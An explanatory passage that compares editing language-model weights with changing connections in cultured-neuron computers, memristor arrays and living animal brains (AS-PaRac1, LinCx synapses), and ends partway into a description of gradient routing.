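Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, began shipping a commercial version called the CL1 in 2025. In *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, Jacobs describes a chip with 59 electrodes in a sealed unit that controls the cells' temperature and gases and filters their waste. Cortical Labs says the neurons stay alive for up to six months. Researchers can buy a unit or send instructions to one over the internet.

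The company itself ran the largest published test, with Honda's research institute. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. Each culture received pulses at one of three rates, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. Software translated activity in three regions of the chip into "turn left", "go forward" or "turn right".

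Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently led to learning. In the top 1% of configurations, the share of moves that matched the smell rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth. Guessing would give 33%. These cultures scored about 25% higher than a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning program, over the same number of steps. A DQN with far more practice did reach a high score.

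Picking the best of many noisy results makes learning look stronger than it is. Zhou and colleagues reassigned the three regions to different moves in the recordings and found that the improvement disappeared. This test can't rule out luck, because the recordings were chosen for their high scores, and reassigning the regions would lower those scores even if they were due to luck. The best settings also worked in other cultures, which is stronger evidence because luck would not explain it. The study is a preprint, and other laboratories have not yet repeated it.

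In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), an outside team at Dresden University of Technology, rented time on a single CL1 culture and tested it on handwritten zeros and ones. Each digit was reduced to 16 pixels and delivered through 16 electrodes. In the best session, the system identified 95.6% of the digits. Much of this accuracy came from a program the researchers had first trained to recognise the culture's responses, which was already right 91.9% of the time before the culture received any feedback. The feedback therefore added at most about four percentage points. With every other way of encoding the digits, accuracy fell once feedback began. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%.

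The Dresden results also show unintended changes in the material. With the same number of feedback electrodes, accuracy was 87.6% on stable electrodes and 83.3% on electrodes whose signals had drifted. In later sessions, activity became concentrated in one small area of the chip, and performance fell even after the researchers adjusted their choice of electrodes.

### Doom and HIVE

In early 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character moved clumsily and often died. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had built the system by pairing the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination did better than the algorithm alone.

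That result suggests that the cells contributed something, but not necessarily by learning. A network whose connections never changed might also help an algorithm by turning the game's signals into richer patterns. A fairer control would replace the neurons with recorded or simulated activity that responds to the game but does not adapt. Without such a control, the demonstration provides little evidence about whether playing Doom changed the synapses.

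In October 2026 the company announced HIVE, which links 15 CL1 units. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the chips divided tasks between them. A Russian news report, *Учёные совершили прорыв в области создания объединенных в сеть компьютерных чипов*, gives more detail. Linking seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from 80% to 99%. On a task of guiding a character across a grid, HIVE scored 80% of the maximum, compared with 40% for a single CL1 and 32% for a DQN. The company presented these preliminary figures at a conference and has not published a study.

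Simple voting could explain most of the gain on symbols. If seven units each choose correctly between two symbols 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time, even if the units never interact. One practical reason for linking them, according to Kagan, who now runs the company, is that no one can rely on every culture to work perfectly every time.

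Other company claims go further than the published findings. Cortical Labs says on its website that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", although researchers designed the feedback and the improvement faded between sessions. It also invites customers to deploy their technology "directly to real neurons", but the customers' code runs on the silicon part of the machine, where it selects pulses and decodes spikes.

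TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports co-founder Hon Weng Chong's claim that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 units and found that a typical one drew 22.7 watts, so Chong may have meant only the cells, without their life support. In August 2026 the company and its partners unveiled a rack of 20 units in Singapore, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that no benchmarks allow a comparison with ordinary servers.

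### How many neurons does each electrode serve?

Sources give different numbers of neurons for a CL1 culture. IO+ and Schottlender and colleagues give about 800,000, while TechSpot gives 200,000. The most direct evidence is the laboratory procedure in Zhou and colleagues' preprint, which placed 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on each mixed chip. Scientific American also gives 200,000 for the Doom culture and says a unit can house 800,000.

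The figure of 800,000 matches DishBrain, whose chips held about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. So 200,000 is the better figure for the CL1 cultures in the navigation and Doom work, and 800,000 is either DishBrain's count or a claimed capacity. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), an earlier paper with Schottlender as first author, gives 8 million for the CL1, probably a tenfold error. All these numbers are either counts of cells placed on a chip or nominal totals, and some cells die after plating.

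The number of electrodes also varies slightly between sources, from 59 to 64, probably because some electrodes serve as an electrical reference or are not available to users. With 59 electrodes and 200,000 neurons, the average is

200,000 / 59 ≈ 3,400 neurons per electrode

The table compares this with DishBrain.

| System | Electrodes | Neurons | Neurons per electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain, whole chip | 26,400 | 800,000 | 30 |
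| DishBrain, electrodes read at once | 1,024 | 800,000 | 780 |
| DishBrain, electrodes delivering pulses | 8 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| CL1 | 59 | 200,000 | 3,400 |
| CL1 at its claimed capacity | 59 | 800,000 | 13,600 |

The CL1 has far fewer contacts than DishBrain, the system that played Pong, although Jacobs describes the CL1's grid as denser. The CL1 can deliver pulses in more places but reads activity in much less detail.

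The gap is much wider for synapses. If each neuron forms 1,000 synapses, a round number for illustration, the culture has 200 million, or about 3.4 million per electrode. A researcher could try to estimate connection strengths by pulsing one electrode and recording the response at another. With 59 electrodes, there are 59 × 58 = 3,422 such measurements, or one for about every 58,000 synapses. Longer recordings contain more information, but very different sets of synapses could still produce the same signals.

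Access is also less even than the average of 3,400 neurons per electrode implies. An electrode detects only nearby neurons, so it may miss most of its 3,400. A pulse can excite fibres that pass near the electrode but belong to cells elsewhere. Kagan and colleagues could not tell whether their pulses acted on the cell bodies of neurons or on their branches.

Writing also interferes with reading, because a pulse hides the much weaker signals from cells. DishBrain's software therefore ignored recordings made just after each pulse. An earlier version did this unreliably, and the researchers suspected that it had counted pulses as neural activity. That would explain why chips without cells had seemed to play Pong in a pilot study.

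### Why stimulation is training and not a direct edit

Zhou and colleagues describe the whole system with a formula. Leaving out some of their notation, it is

y = d(b(e(x)))

where x is the information from the game, e turns it into pulses, b is the culture's response, and d turns that response into an action y. The experimenter chooses e and d exactly. The culture's response depends on its internal state θ, which includes the strengths of its synapses, and that state changes after each step:

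θ_next = g(feedback, θ)

The experimenter also chooses the feedback, but the network changes itself through g, the tissue's own plasticity, and no one has a full formula for g. ROME can compute a new matrix and replace the old one with it, whereas in a culture no one can directly supply a value for θ. Zhou and colleagues call what cultures do "learning" and reserve "training" for the algorithms that adjust artificial networks.

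An experimenter can still try to choose which connections change. When one neuron repeatedly fires just before another, the synapse from the first to the second often strengthens, and the reverse order often weakens it. Repeatedly pulsing electrode A shortly before electrode B could therefore strengthen connections from neurons near A to those near B. But the pulses would reach thousands of neurons at once, and their activity would spread to others. Even fine-tuning one layer of a language model is more selective, because it leaves the other layers unchanged. Optical and genetic methods can target synapses more selectively than electrodes can.

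The feedback can also make a culture worse at its task. In Zhou and colleagues' worst configurations, the share of correct moves started below chance, at 21%, and fell to 16% over five episodes, while chips without cells showed no such decline. The researchers interpret this as the cells adapting in a way that did not help with the task. They could detect this only from the culture's behaviour, because they had no list of connections to compare before and after.

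### Polymer fibres and nanowires

Non-living materials avoid some of these problems because they need no feeding and do not fire on their own. One example is the polymer fibres that Kamila Janzakova and colleagues grew between gold wires in a liquid in 2021.

One fibre between two wires is easy to read. A researcher applies a small voltage, measures the current and divides the current by the voltage to get the conductance, which serves as the weight. Further growth can thicken the fibre and raise its conductance. Voltage can also drive ions from the liquid into or out of the plastic, which changes how well it conducts, but this effect may fade as the ions move back. Thinning a thick fibre is harder than growing it.

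Connections become ambiguous to read once fibres branch. Suppose three contacts connect through a hidden branch point, and each of the three arms has a conductance of 3 units. Current between any two contacts passes through two arms in a row, which gives a conductance of 1.5. Now suppose instead that each pair of contacts has its own fibre with a conductance of 1. The direct path gives 1 and the detour through the third contact adds 0.5, for the same total of 1.5. No steady electrical measurement at the contacts can distinguish the two networks. A microscope could distinguish them by the fibres' shape, but it would not show their conductance.

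This problem is much greater in nanowire networks. Researchers typically scatter silver wires over a surface so that they cross at random. Each wire is far thinner than a hair and coated with a thin insulator. Each crossing is a potential connection. A voltage can push silver atoms through the insulator until they form a bridge, which makes the crossing conduct much better. When the voltage stops, weak bridges tend to break up, so the network has a short memory of its past inputs.

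A small network may have thousands of crossings and only a few dozen contacts, most of them at some distance from any given crossing. A voltage between two contacts spreads through the whole network and strengthens whichever path carries most of the current. As with neurons, the operator chooses the signal, but the material determines which connections change.

Engineers often accept this and leave the network as it is. In an approach called reservoir computing, the tangled network turns each input into a complicated pattern, and engineers train a simple program to read the answer from that pattern. All the trained weights are in the program, where an editor can read and set them. The program in the Dresden experiment did a similar job for living neurons. Editing such a program changes the system's behaviour but does not change the grown network.

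### Memristor arrays as a contrast

A memristor is a component whose conductance depends on the voltages it has received and stays roughly the same when the power is off. Manufacturers can lay memristors out in a regular grid, with one at every crossing of a row and a column. If row i carries the voltage V_i and the component at row i and column j has conductance G_ij, the current from that column is

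I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + G_3j V_3 + …

This is the same weighted sum that a unit in an artificial network computes, so the grid multiplies an input by a weight matrix in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two memristors.

An editor can address each component in such a grid through its row and column. To set a component, the controller applies a pulse, measures the conductance, and repeats until it is close enough to the target. In principle, an editor could therefore write a ROME edit into a memristor array. But the edit may change every weight in its matrix, so the controller might have to reset every component in the grid, and small errors in each setting would add to the edit's own side effects.

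The settings then drift. In phase-change memory, a common type of component for this purpose, conductance tends to fall according to

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t is the time since the component was set, t₀ is the time of the first measurement, and ν is a small number that differs between components. With ν = 0.05, a component measured one second after setting keeps 89% of its conductance after ten seconds and 57% after a day. If all of them drifted at the same rate, the system could simply amplify the output. But with ν = 0.03 a component would keep 71% after a day, and with ν = 0.07 only 45%, so the balance between weights shifts.

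A controller can correct this by measuring the components again and resetting them to their target values, if it has stored a list of those values. The list is an ordinary file that also serves as a backup. Memristor arrays are therefore physical networks that people can edit directly, but they are built to a plan that gives every connection an address. Growing a network doesn't give its connections such addresses.

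### Mortal computation and the missing backup

Even a complete list of settings is useful only on hardware that responds to them in a known way. This problem arises in what Hinton called mortal computation, in which learning comes to depend on the quirks of one device. In the Humphrey example, suppose a device has one adjustable setting for each university, and each score is the setting multiplied by a factor that varies between devices and that nobody has measured. Training adjusts the settings until device A gives the right answer, Michigan. If someone then copies them to device B, the scores may differ enough to change the answer.

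| Score for | Setting | Factor in A | Score in A | Factor in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity College | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.38 |
| Michigan | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Device B answers Trinity, although its settings are identical to device A's. Training had compensated for device A's factors without anyone knowing what they were. An engineer who measured the factors in both devices could work out that B needs settings of about 0.91 and 1.33. This is easy with two connections, but a culture has hundreds of millions of synapses, no layout in common with other cultures, and no settings to copy.

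Hinton's 2022 paper proposes copying the behaviour instead. The new device trains on the old one's responses, including how strongly it favours each wrong answer, until its own responses approximately match. This method, called distillation, needs no access to the connections, but it only works while the original still behaves as it should. Before making a risky change to a culture, someone would have to train a second culture or record a large set of the first one's responses.

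Freezing does not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues stored their neurons in liquid nitrogen, but as loose cells, before they had formed a network on a chip. Thawing another vial provides more cells of the same kind, but untrained. If a change goes wrong, the operator can try to train the culture back to its old behaviour or start again with a new one. The operator must start again anyway when the cells die.

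The procedure did carry over in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, since stimulation settings found with some cultures also produced learning in others. WeightCode's procedure for editing artificial networks also carried over, but its programs could read every weight they had to change, whereas a stimulation procedure depends on each new culture to make the changes itself.

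## Can connections be edited in living neural tissue?

Researchers have edited connections in living animals, although far less precisely than in a language model. They have shrunk synapses that had just grown stronger, which made mice lose a newly learned skill, and they have added synapses between chosen types of neuron. These methods give the cells new genes, whose proteins act at the connections, whereas the electrodes in a cultured-neuron computer can change connections only indirectly, by delivering pulses. None of them can set a chosen synapse to a chosen strength.

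### How learning changes synapses

At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical, and receptors on the receiving neuron respond by letting charged particles in. In the outer layer of a mammal's brain, most of the synapses that excite the receiving neuron sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs along its branches. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* (Costa, Dines and Lamprecht, 2020) explains that a spine with a larger head tends to contain more receptors, so the same signal has a larger effect. A spine's size is therefore a rough guide to the strength of its synapse.

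Intense activity can enlarge a spine and strengthen its synapse for a long time, which biologists call long-term potentiation. Other patterns of activity shrink spines and weaken synapses. These changes can be very local. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) reports that when researchers stimulated single spines, those spines grew and their synapses strengthened, but the synapses on neighbouring spines did not.

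Stronger synapses could store a memory by making the same neurons fire together again. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C too weakly to make it fire. If learning enlarges the spine where they connect, the next signal from A is more likely to make C fire. If this happens at many synapses, a cue that reaches a few of the neurons active during learning could reactivate the whole group.

Learning can also remove connections. Costa and colleagues report that teaching mice to fear a sound eliminated spines in one part of the frontal cortex, and that training them out of that fear led to new ones. An editing method that could change only strengthened spines would miss anything the brain had stored by removing spines.

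For a long time, the evidence that synapses hold memories was a correlation between learning and changes in spines. To show that a memory depends on particular synapses, researchers had to change only those synapses.

### Shrinking the spines that learning enlarged

Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues reported such an experiment in 2015, in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*. They designed a protein, AS-PaRac1, that collects in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. It works in three steps:

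1. Activity makes a neuron produce the protein. The genetic instructions include parts of *Arc*, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active, and these parts direct the instructions to branches that are receiving signals.
2. The protein gathers in growing spines. Part of it comes from PSD-95, a protein found just beneath the receptors, and an enlarging spine captures far more PSD-95 than a small, stable one. A fluorescent part makes the tagged spines visible under a microscope.
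3. Blue light activates the remaining part, a form of Rac1, which reorganises the spine's internal skeleton. In the dark, another piece of the protein blocks Rac1. Light unfolds that piece, and the spine shrinks.

In slices of brain tissue, light shrank the tagged spines and did not affect untagged spines right beside them. However, Costa and colleagues describe other experiments in which active Rac1 enlarged spines or kept them large, and suggest that its effect depends on the neurons, the timing and the method. The same light therefore may not shrink spines everywhere in the brain.

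For the main experiment, Hayashi-Takagi's team put the protein into the motor cortex of mice and trained the mice to stay on a rotating rod. In the upper layers of the cortex, training changed about 15% of the spines in about 16% of the neurons. Blue light then made the mice worse at the task, and the decline was largest in those that had improved most during training. Mice with only a fluorescent marker kept the skill under the same light.

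The loss was also specific. Shrinking spines that a different motor task had strengthened, in the same part of the cortex, did not affect the rod skill. In mice that learned the rod task and then learned to walk along a beam, more than half of the spines strengthened by beam training had not been strengthened by rod training. The two tasks shared more neurons than spines, so targeting synapses was more precise than targeting whole cells.

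Light disrupted the skill when applied immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. The researchers suggest that by the second day the protein marks spines that have grown spontaneously, not those that grew during learning. If so, the skill may still depend on the original spines, which the light would no longer affect.

This method comes closer than the others to editing individual synapses. UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports that the tagged spines lay in 10–20% of neurons, with about 100 of them labelled. But the researchers choose a brain region and a training session rather than individual spines, and any spines that grow become tagged. The edit resembles subtracting a task vector from a language model, except that the light shrinks the tagged spines without any record of how much each one had grown.

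Light cannot enlarge the spines again, but when the researchers retrained mice on the rod for two days after erasing the skill, many of the same spines strengthened a second time. Fewer spines grew back in mice that spent those two days in their cages. The shrinkage therefore did not fully reverse on its own within two days, although the skill might still have returned later without practice.

### Does a weakened memory come back?

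Another experiment with light-sensitive Rac1 shows why the timing of the test matters. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave mice a foot shock in a particular chamber and measured memory by how much the mice froze when they returned to it. A genetic switch made the hippocampal neurons that were active during the shock produce light-sensitive Rac1.

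Blue light delivered four days later weakened the memory within hours. By day 7 the memory had recovered to what Lv and colleagues call "a normal or intermediate level". Elsewhere they use "intermediate" for this memory's usual level, so it may have recovered fully. A chemical sign of Rac1 activity had also returned to its usual level by then.

A drug that blocks Rac1 sped up the recovery. It restored the memory within three hours, to a higher level than usual, when given just after the memory test that followed the light. It prevented the loss when given before the light. A week of the drug also revived a memory that had faded naturally over 14 days. In these mice, extra Rac1 activity suppressed the memory without destroying it.

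The recovery shows that a poor score soon after the light is weak evidence of permanent erasure. It does not show that the lost motor skill would also have returned, because the two experiments used different kinds of memory and different brain regions, and Lv and colleagues put Rac1 into whole neurons, not just strengthened spines. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* (Gobbo and Cattaneo, 2020) gives a figure of about 30,000 synapses for a single neuron in this part of the hippocampus. Language models can also regain supposedly removed facts after further training, while the mice needed only time.

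A memory might also survive the loss of its strengthened synapses. In an experiment described by Hoshiba and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug after a fearful experience to prevent the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice later seemed to have forgotten the experience, but they showed fear again when light directly activated the neurons that had been active during it.

Strengthened synapses may therefore let an ordinary cue retrieve a memory, though the memory also depends on which neurons are grouped together. The review *Engram neurons* (2023) similarly describes synapse loss as reducing access to stored information. On this view, shrinking spines would be more like blocking access to a memory than deleting it. The immediate effect is the same for an animal that needs the skill or memory in everyday life, but anyone trying to remove it permanently would also have to test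 whether other cues or direct stimulation could bring it back.

Nabavi and colleagues (2014) created an artificial fear memory, disrupted it by weakening synapses, and restored it by strengthening them again. This is better evidence of reversible control than either Rac1 experiment, because the same kind of intervention both removed and restored the response. But Gobbo and Cattaneo point out that such experiments do not work at the level of single synapses. Nabavi's team changed a whole pathway, and strengthening it again brought back an existing memory.

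### Adding electrical synapses to worms

An editor can add new synapses instead of changing existing ones. In *Rewiring neural circuits by the insertion of ectopic electrical synapses*, Rabinowitch, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2014) did this in *C. elegans*, a small worm with 302 neurons. They added electrical synapses because these may need only one kind of protein, while a chemical synapse needs hundreds.

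An electrical synapse is a set of channels that join two touching cells, so that current can flow directly between them. In the simplest case, the current from cell 1 to cell 2 is

I = g(V₁ − V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the cells' voltages and g is the conductance of the connection. If cell 1 is 20 millivolts above cell 2, current flows into cell 2 and raises its voltage. If it is 20 millivolts below, current flows the other way. The connection pulls the two voltages together, whereas a weight in a language model acts in one direction and can be negative.

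Mammals build these channels from proteins called connexins, and worms use a different family, the innexins. The two families do not seem to combine, so Rabinowitch and colleagues could put a mouse connexin, Cx36, into two worm neurons and expect it to connect them without joining either neuron to the worm's own electrical synapses.

The researchers first connected two of the worms' salt-sensing neurons by adding Cx36 to both. Normally, one responds when the salt concentration rises and the other when it falls. After they were connected, either change activated both neurons. The worms also became worse at finding salt.

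The second edit reversed the effect of an existing connection. When a worm smells benzaldehyde, which attracts it, the sensory neuron AWC becomes less active. AWC normally inhibits the neuron AIY, so AIY becomes more active. After the edit, AIY's activity fell along with AWC's, because the new electrical synapse outweighed the inhibitory chemical one. The worms largely stopped moving towards the smell. Makin (2026), in *Designer synapses edit brain circuits in living animals*, writes that they began to avoid it, but Rabinowitch and colleagues report a loss of attraction.

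These edits targeted a connection between two known neurons, which is possible because *C. elegans* has so few neurons and researchers have mapped their connections. Adding the connection had a predictable effect on the neurons' responses. However, the worms carried the new gene throughout their lives, so the researchers could compare edited worms with others but not switch the connection on and off in the same animal.

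### Two proteins that dock only with each other

Cx36 is much less suitable for editing a mammal's brain, because Cx36 in one cell can connect to Cx36 in another. Two touching cells each contribute half a channel, a ring of six connexins, and the halves dock to form a complete channel. Putting Cx36 into two types of neuron could therefore also join neurons of the same type to one another, and mammals' neurons already contain Cx36. This problem appeared on a small scale in the worms, where putting Cx36 into the AWC neurons alone weakened the response to benzaldehyde, probably by joining the left and right AWC neurons.

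To avoid this, Ransey, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse*, designed a pair of connexins that dock only with each other. They called the method LinCx, short for "long-term integration of circuits using connexins". One neuron type receives the first protein and another receives the second, so a channel should form only where the two types touch. Makin quotes Kafui Dzirasa, who worked on the study, comparing ordinary connexins to stickers and the new ones to opposite ends of magnets.

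The starting proteins were Cx34.7 and Cx35 from white perch, a fish. To test which versions dock, the researchers developed an assay called FETCH:

1. They put one connexin, with a green label, into a batch of human kidney cells, and another connexin, with a red label, into a second batch.
2. They mixed the batches and left the cells in contact for about a day. Cells regularly take in old channels from their surfaces. If the halves have docked, a cell takes in its neighbour's half along with its own.
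3. They counted how many labelled cells contained both colours.

The score is

100 × both colours / (green only + red only + both colours)

For example, a sample with 400 green cells, 300 red cells and 300 cells with both colours has a score of 30%. Some cells show both colours even when nothing docks, so Ransey and colleagues measured 92 samples in which they expected no docking. The average score in these samples was 1.5%.

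The researchers tested about 70 mutations and found several pairs that docked better than the natural pair. But every suitable version of Cx34.7 also docked with the mammals' own Cx36. They then simulated the proteins and identified four positions where electric charges help the halves attach. In both natural proteins, three of these positions are negative and one is positive.

Making all four positions negative in Cx35 and positive in Cx34.7 was meant to make each protein repel itself and attract the other, but it failed because the altered Cx34.7 did not reach the cell's surface properly. A version with three positive positions worked. The table shows the scores for the final pair.

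| Pair | Cells with both colours |
|---|---|
| Engineered Cx34.7 and engineered Cx35 | 35.7% |
| Natural Cx34.7 and natural Cx35 | 12.0% |
| Cx36 and Cx36 | 15.2% |
| Engineered Cx34.7 with itself | 1.1% |
| Engineered Cx35 with itself | 1.2% |
| Engineered Cx34.7 and Cx36 | 1.0% |
| Engineered Cx35 and Cx36 | 1.5% |
| Non-docking controls | 1.5% |

The two proteins also did not dock with Cx43, the main connexin in astrocytes, which are support cells in the brain. In frog eggs, the engineered pair carried less current than the natural pair, so a higher docking score does not mean a stronger connection. The engineered Cx34.7 also connected to itself in frog eggs, though not in human kidney cells or in worms.

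The assay supports the pair's selectivity against the most important alternatives, but some uncertainty remains about other connexins in the brain. Ransey and colleagues could not test every human connexin, and the engineered proteins had intermediate scores with Cx31.3, which is present in the brain. The new proteins might also mix with Cx36 inside a single ring, which could change what that ring docks with.

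### Two edited circuits in mice

Ransey and colleagues then used viruses to deliver the genes to mice. They made the first edit in the prefrontal cortex, where pyramidal neurons excite inhibitory neurons called PV+ neurons, which inhibit them in return. Only PV+ neurons produced the second protein. The virus carrying the gene for the first protein was less selective, so neurons other than pyramidal ones may also have produced that protein.

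The researchers recorded slow and fast rhythms of electrical activity that partly reflect the firing of the two cell types. In edited mice, the strength of the fast rhythm followed the slow rhythm more closely, but neither rhythm became stronger overall. They also recorded individual neurons in three edited and three control mice. In edited mice, 17% of pyramidal and PV+ pairs fired within a few milliseconds of each other, compared with 11% in controls. This comparison covers more than 5,600 pairs, but they come from only six animals and are not independent, so the very small p-value overstates the certainty.

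The edited mice spent more time near another mouse in a social test and explored a new arena more. Their pyramidal neurons also fired less often, so the change in behaviour might come from lower activity as well as from closer timing between the two cell types.

The second edit connected two distant regions, the infralimbic cortex and the medial dorsal thalamus. Neurons in the cortex send long fibres to the thalamus, so putting the first protein in the cortex and the second in the thalamus could create electrical synapses where those fibres end. Activity in the two regions became more closely linked. Stimulating the cortex with light produced a larger response in the thalamus than it had nine days earlier, when the cells had made little of the second protein. The response hardly changed in control mice.

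The researchers tested behaviour by suspending mice by their tails on two days. Mice usually struggle less on the second day, which researchers treat as an adaptation to stress. Control mice struggled less, but edited mice struggled about as much as on the first day. Both groups moved a similar amount in an open arena, so the edit did not simply make the mice more active.

The table gives the main results for groups of mice. The effect size is the difference between groups divided by the typical spread within them. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the edit did nothing.

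| Result | Edited mice | Control mice | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal rhythms more closely linked | 11 | 14 | 0.99 | 0.013, one-sided |
| Stronger social preference | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 | 1.1 | 0.012, one-sided |
| Cortex and thalamus more closely linked | 9 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.033, one-sided |
| Larger response in the thalamus | 9 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.043, one-sided |
| Less adaptation to tail suspension | 10 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

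These effects are large, but the groups are small. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction. Ransey and colleagues had a reason to predict stronger links, but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, putting those for both thalamus recordings above the usual limit of 0.05. The tail-suspension result does not have this weakness. It also fits the team's earlier work, in which stimulating the thalamus in time with cortical activity had a similar effect on behaviour.

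That earlier method needed equipment to record the cortex and send light to the thalamus, while the new synapse works without outside signals. The earlier method is like adding a steering vector each time a language model runs, and the new synapse is like writing the same vector into the model's biases. But the edit to the mouse brain is less predictable, because the cells' own properties affect how much current passes. The brain may also change its chemical synapses in response to the new ones, and Ransey and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the effect.

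LinCx targets a pair of cell types in a chosen region, not individual synapses. It can affect every place where cells with its two proteins touch, but it cannot connect cells that do not touch. The editor has no direct control over the strength of each connection. The cells keep making the proteins, and the design has no off switch, so the edit is harder to reverse than a change to a weight file.

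### Preventing excessive grooming

*Synaptic editing of frontostriatal circuitry prevents excessive grooming in SAPAP3-deficient mice* (Walder-Christensen, Soliman and colleagues, 2025), a related study, suggests that the choice of cell type matters a great deal. It used LinCx in mice that lack the gene *Sapap3*. These mice groom so much that they injure their faces, and researchers use them to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. The study appeared as a preprint more than a year before the main LinCx paper.

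The researchers put the first protein into the orbitofrontal cortex and the second into the striatum, a deeper region that receives signals from that cortex. They varied which striatal neurons made the second protein, then compared the mice with others that had only fluorescent markers.

| Neurons with the second protein | Grooming | Facial injuries after 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PV+ neurons | Less at 5 and 15 weeks | Smaller |
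| Many types | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Types other than PV+ | Less at 5 weeks only | No significant difference |
| Projection neurons with D1 receptors | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Projection neurons with D2 receptors | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Neither protein alone had a significant effect, which suggests that the benefit came from the connection rather than from the virus or the extra protein. The evidence that only PV+ neurons work is less complete. Grooming in the PV+ group was not significantly lower at 10 weeks, and the mice used to test the D1 and D2 neurons started with smaller injuries, so they had less room to improve. The lack of a significant effect in one group also doesn't show that the effect was smaller there than in another group.

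The edit only partly restored normal brain activity. Projection neurons in the striatum fired less often in mice without *Sapap3* than in healthy mice, and the edit reduced their firing further. But it also weakened the unusually close link between the timing of their firing and activity in the cortex. That second change may have prevented the excessive grooming. The mice remained anxious, another trait of animals that lack the gene.

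The researchers edited young mice before the problem had fully developed, so the result shows prevention, not repair of an established habit. It also shows that an edit can help without correcting the original fault. The *Sapap3* gene was still missing, but the new electrical synapses compensated for some of the effects of its absence.

### Writing something new

Strengthening a connection does not by itself write a chosen memory. Researchers can use ROME to calculate how to write a new fact because they can read the whole matrix. To write a particular memory in a brain, they would presumably need to know which synapses to change and by how much. LinCx gives many cells the same kind of new connection, while AS-PaRac1 weakens a pattern that learning has already created.

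Of these experiments, a test of LinCx in worms came closest to writing something the researchers had chosen. *C. elegans* has no inborn favourite temperature, but it learns to seek the temperature at which it has found food. This preference depends partly on the synapse between the temperature-sensing neuron AFD and another neuron, AIY. When Ransey and colleagues connected the two with the engineered proteins, the worms moved towards warmth, while unedited worms moved towards the cold. The edit gave the worms a preference that they would normally have had to learn. It worked because researchers understood this small circuit well, but it only made the worms seek warmth and did not let the researchers set a temperature of their choice.

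Researchers can also try to create a memory by activating neurons. Hoshiba and colleagues cite an experiment by Carrillo-Reid and colleagues, who used light to repeatedly activate a chosen group of neurons in mice. The neurons later began to fire together without the light. The researchers chose the pattern, but plasticity determined which synapses changed, so this was closer to training than to a direct edit. The experiment didn't establish that the new pattern meant anything to the mice.

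Gobbo and Cattaneo describe a more selective tool, SA-Ch, that may help test what a pattern of strengthened synapses means. Like AS-PaRac1, this protein collects in strengthened spines, but it contains a channel that opens under light, so researchers could use it to activate those synapses instead of shrinking them. If activating them brought back a memory, it would be evidence that the tagged synapses can trigger it, whereas the loss of a skill after shrinkage shows only that the skill needs them. Composing a new memory would still be harder than activating an old one.

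### What researchers have tried in human tissue

The human evidence for LinCx is at a much earlier stage. The docking assay used human kidney cells, which are easy to grow and modify genetically. The tests showed that human cells can make the proteins and form channels from them, but not how human neurons would respond to the extra connections over weeks or months.

In June 2026, Dzirasa told Makin that his team was putting the proteins into human organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, to test whether human tissue could tolerate them. So the team was still testing safety and had not yet tried to change what the tissue does. Even if the cells tolerate the proteins, Dzirasa expects each pair of cell types to need its own tests, because the same synapse can have different effects in different circuits.

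## Can a network be trained so that it is easier to edit later?

Someone editing an ordinarily trained network has to find which weights a fact or ability depends on, and this search often gives little help in choosing where to edit. Some researchers try to avoid the search by controlling where a network stores what it learns during training. So far, this has helped more with removing a whole subject or adding new facts than with correcting a single fact.

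### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, any example can shift any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the designer label some of the examples and decide which parts of the network each label may change. In its simplest form, the update to one weight w is

change in w = −η (m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + …)

where g₁ is the gradient from the first example (how fast the error on that example rises with w), η is the step size, and m₁ is 1 if the example may change w and 0 if it may not. Ordinary training sets every m to 1. Suppose a story about a dog gives a gradient of 0.2 for some weight, and a story about a forest gives 0.5. Normally the weight would fall by 0.7η. If the designer has reserved other weights for forests, it falls by only 0.2η. The masks restrict learning only, and the whole network still takes part in each prediction.

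Cloud and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of trees from a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories:

1. They labelled every story that contained a word such as "forest" or "tree", about a fifth of the total.
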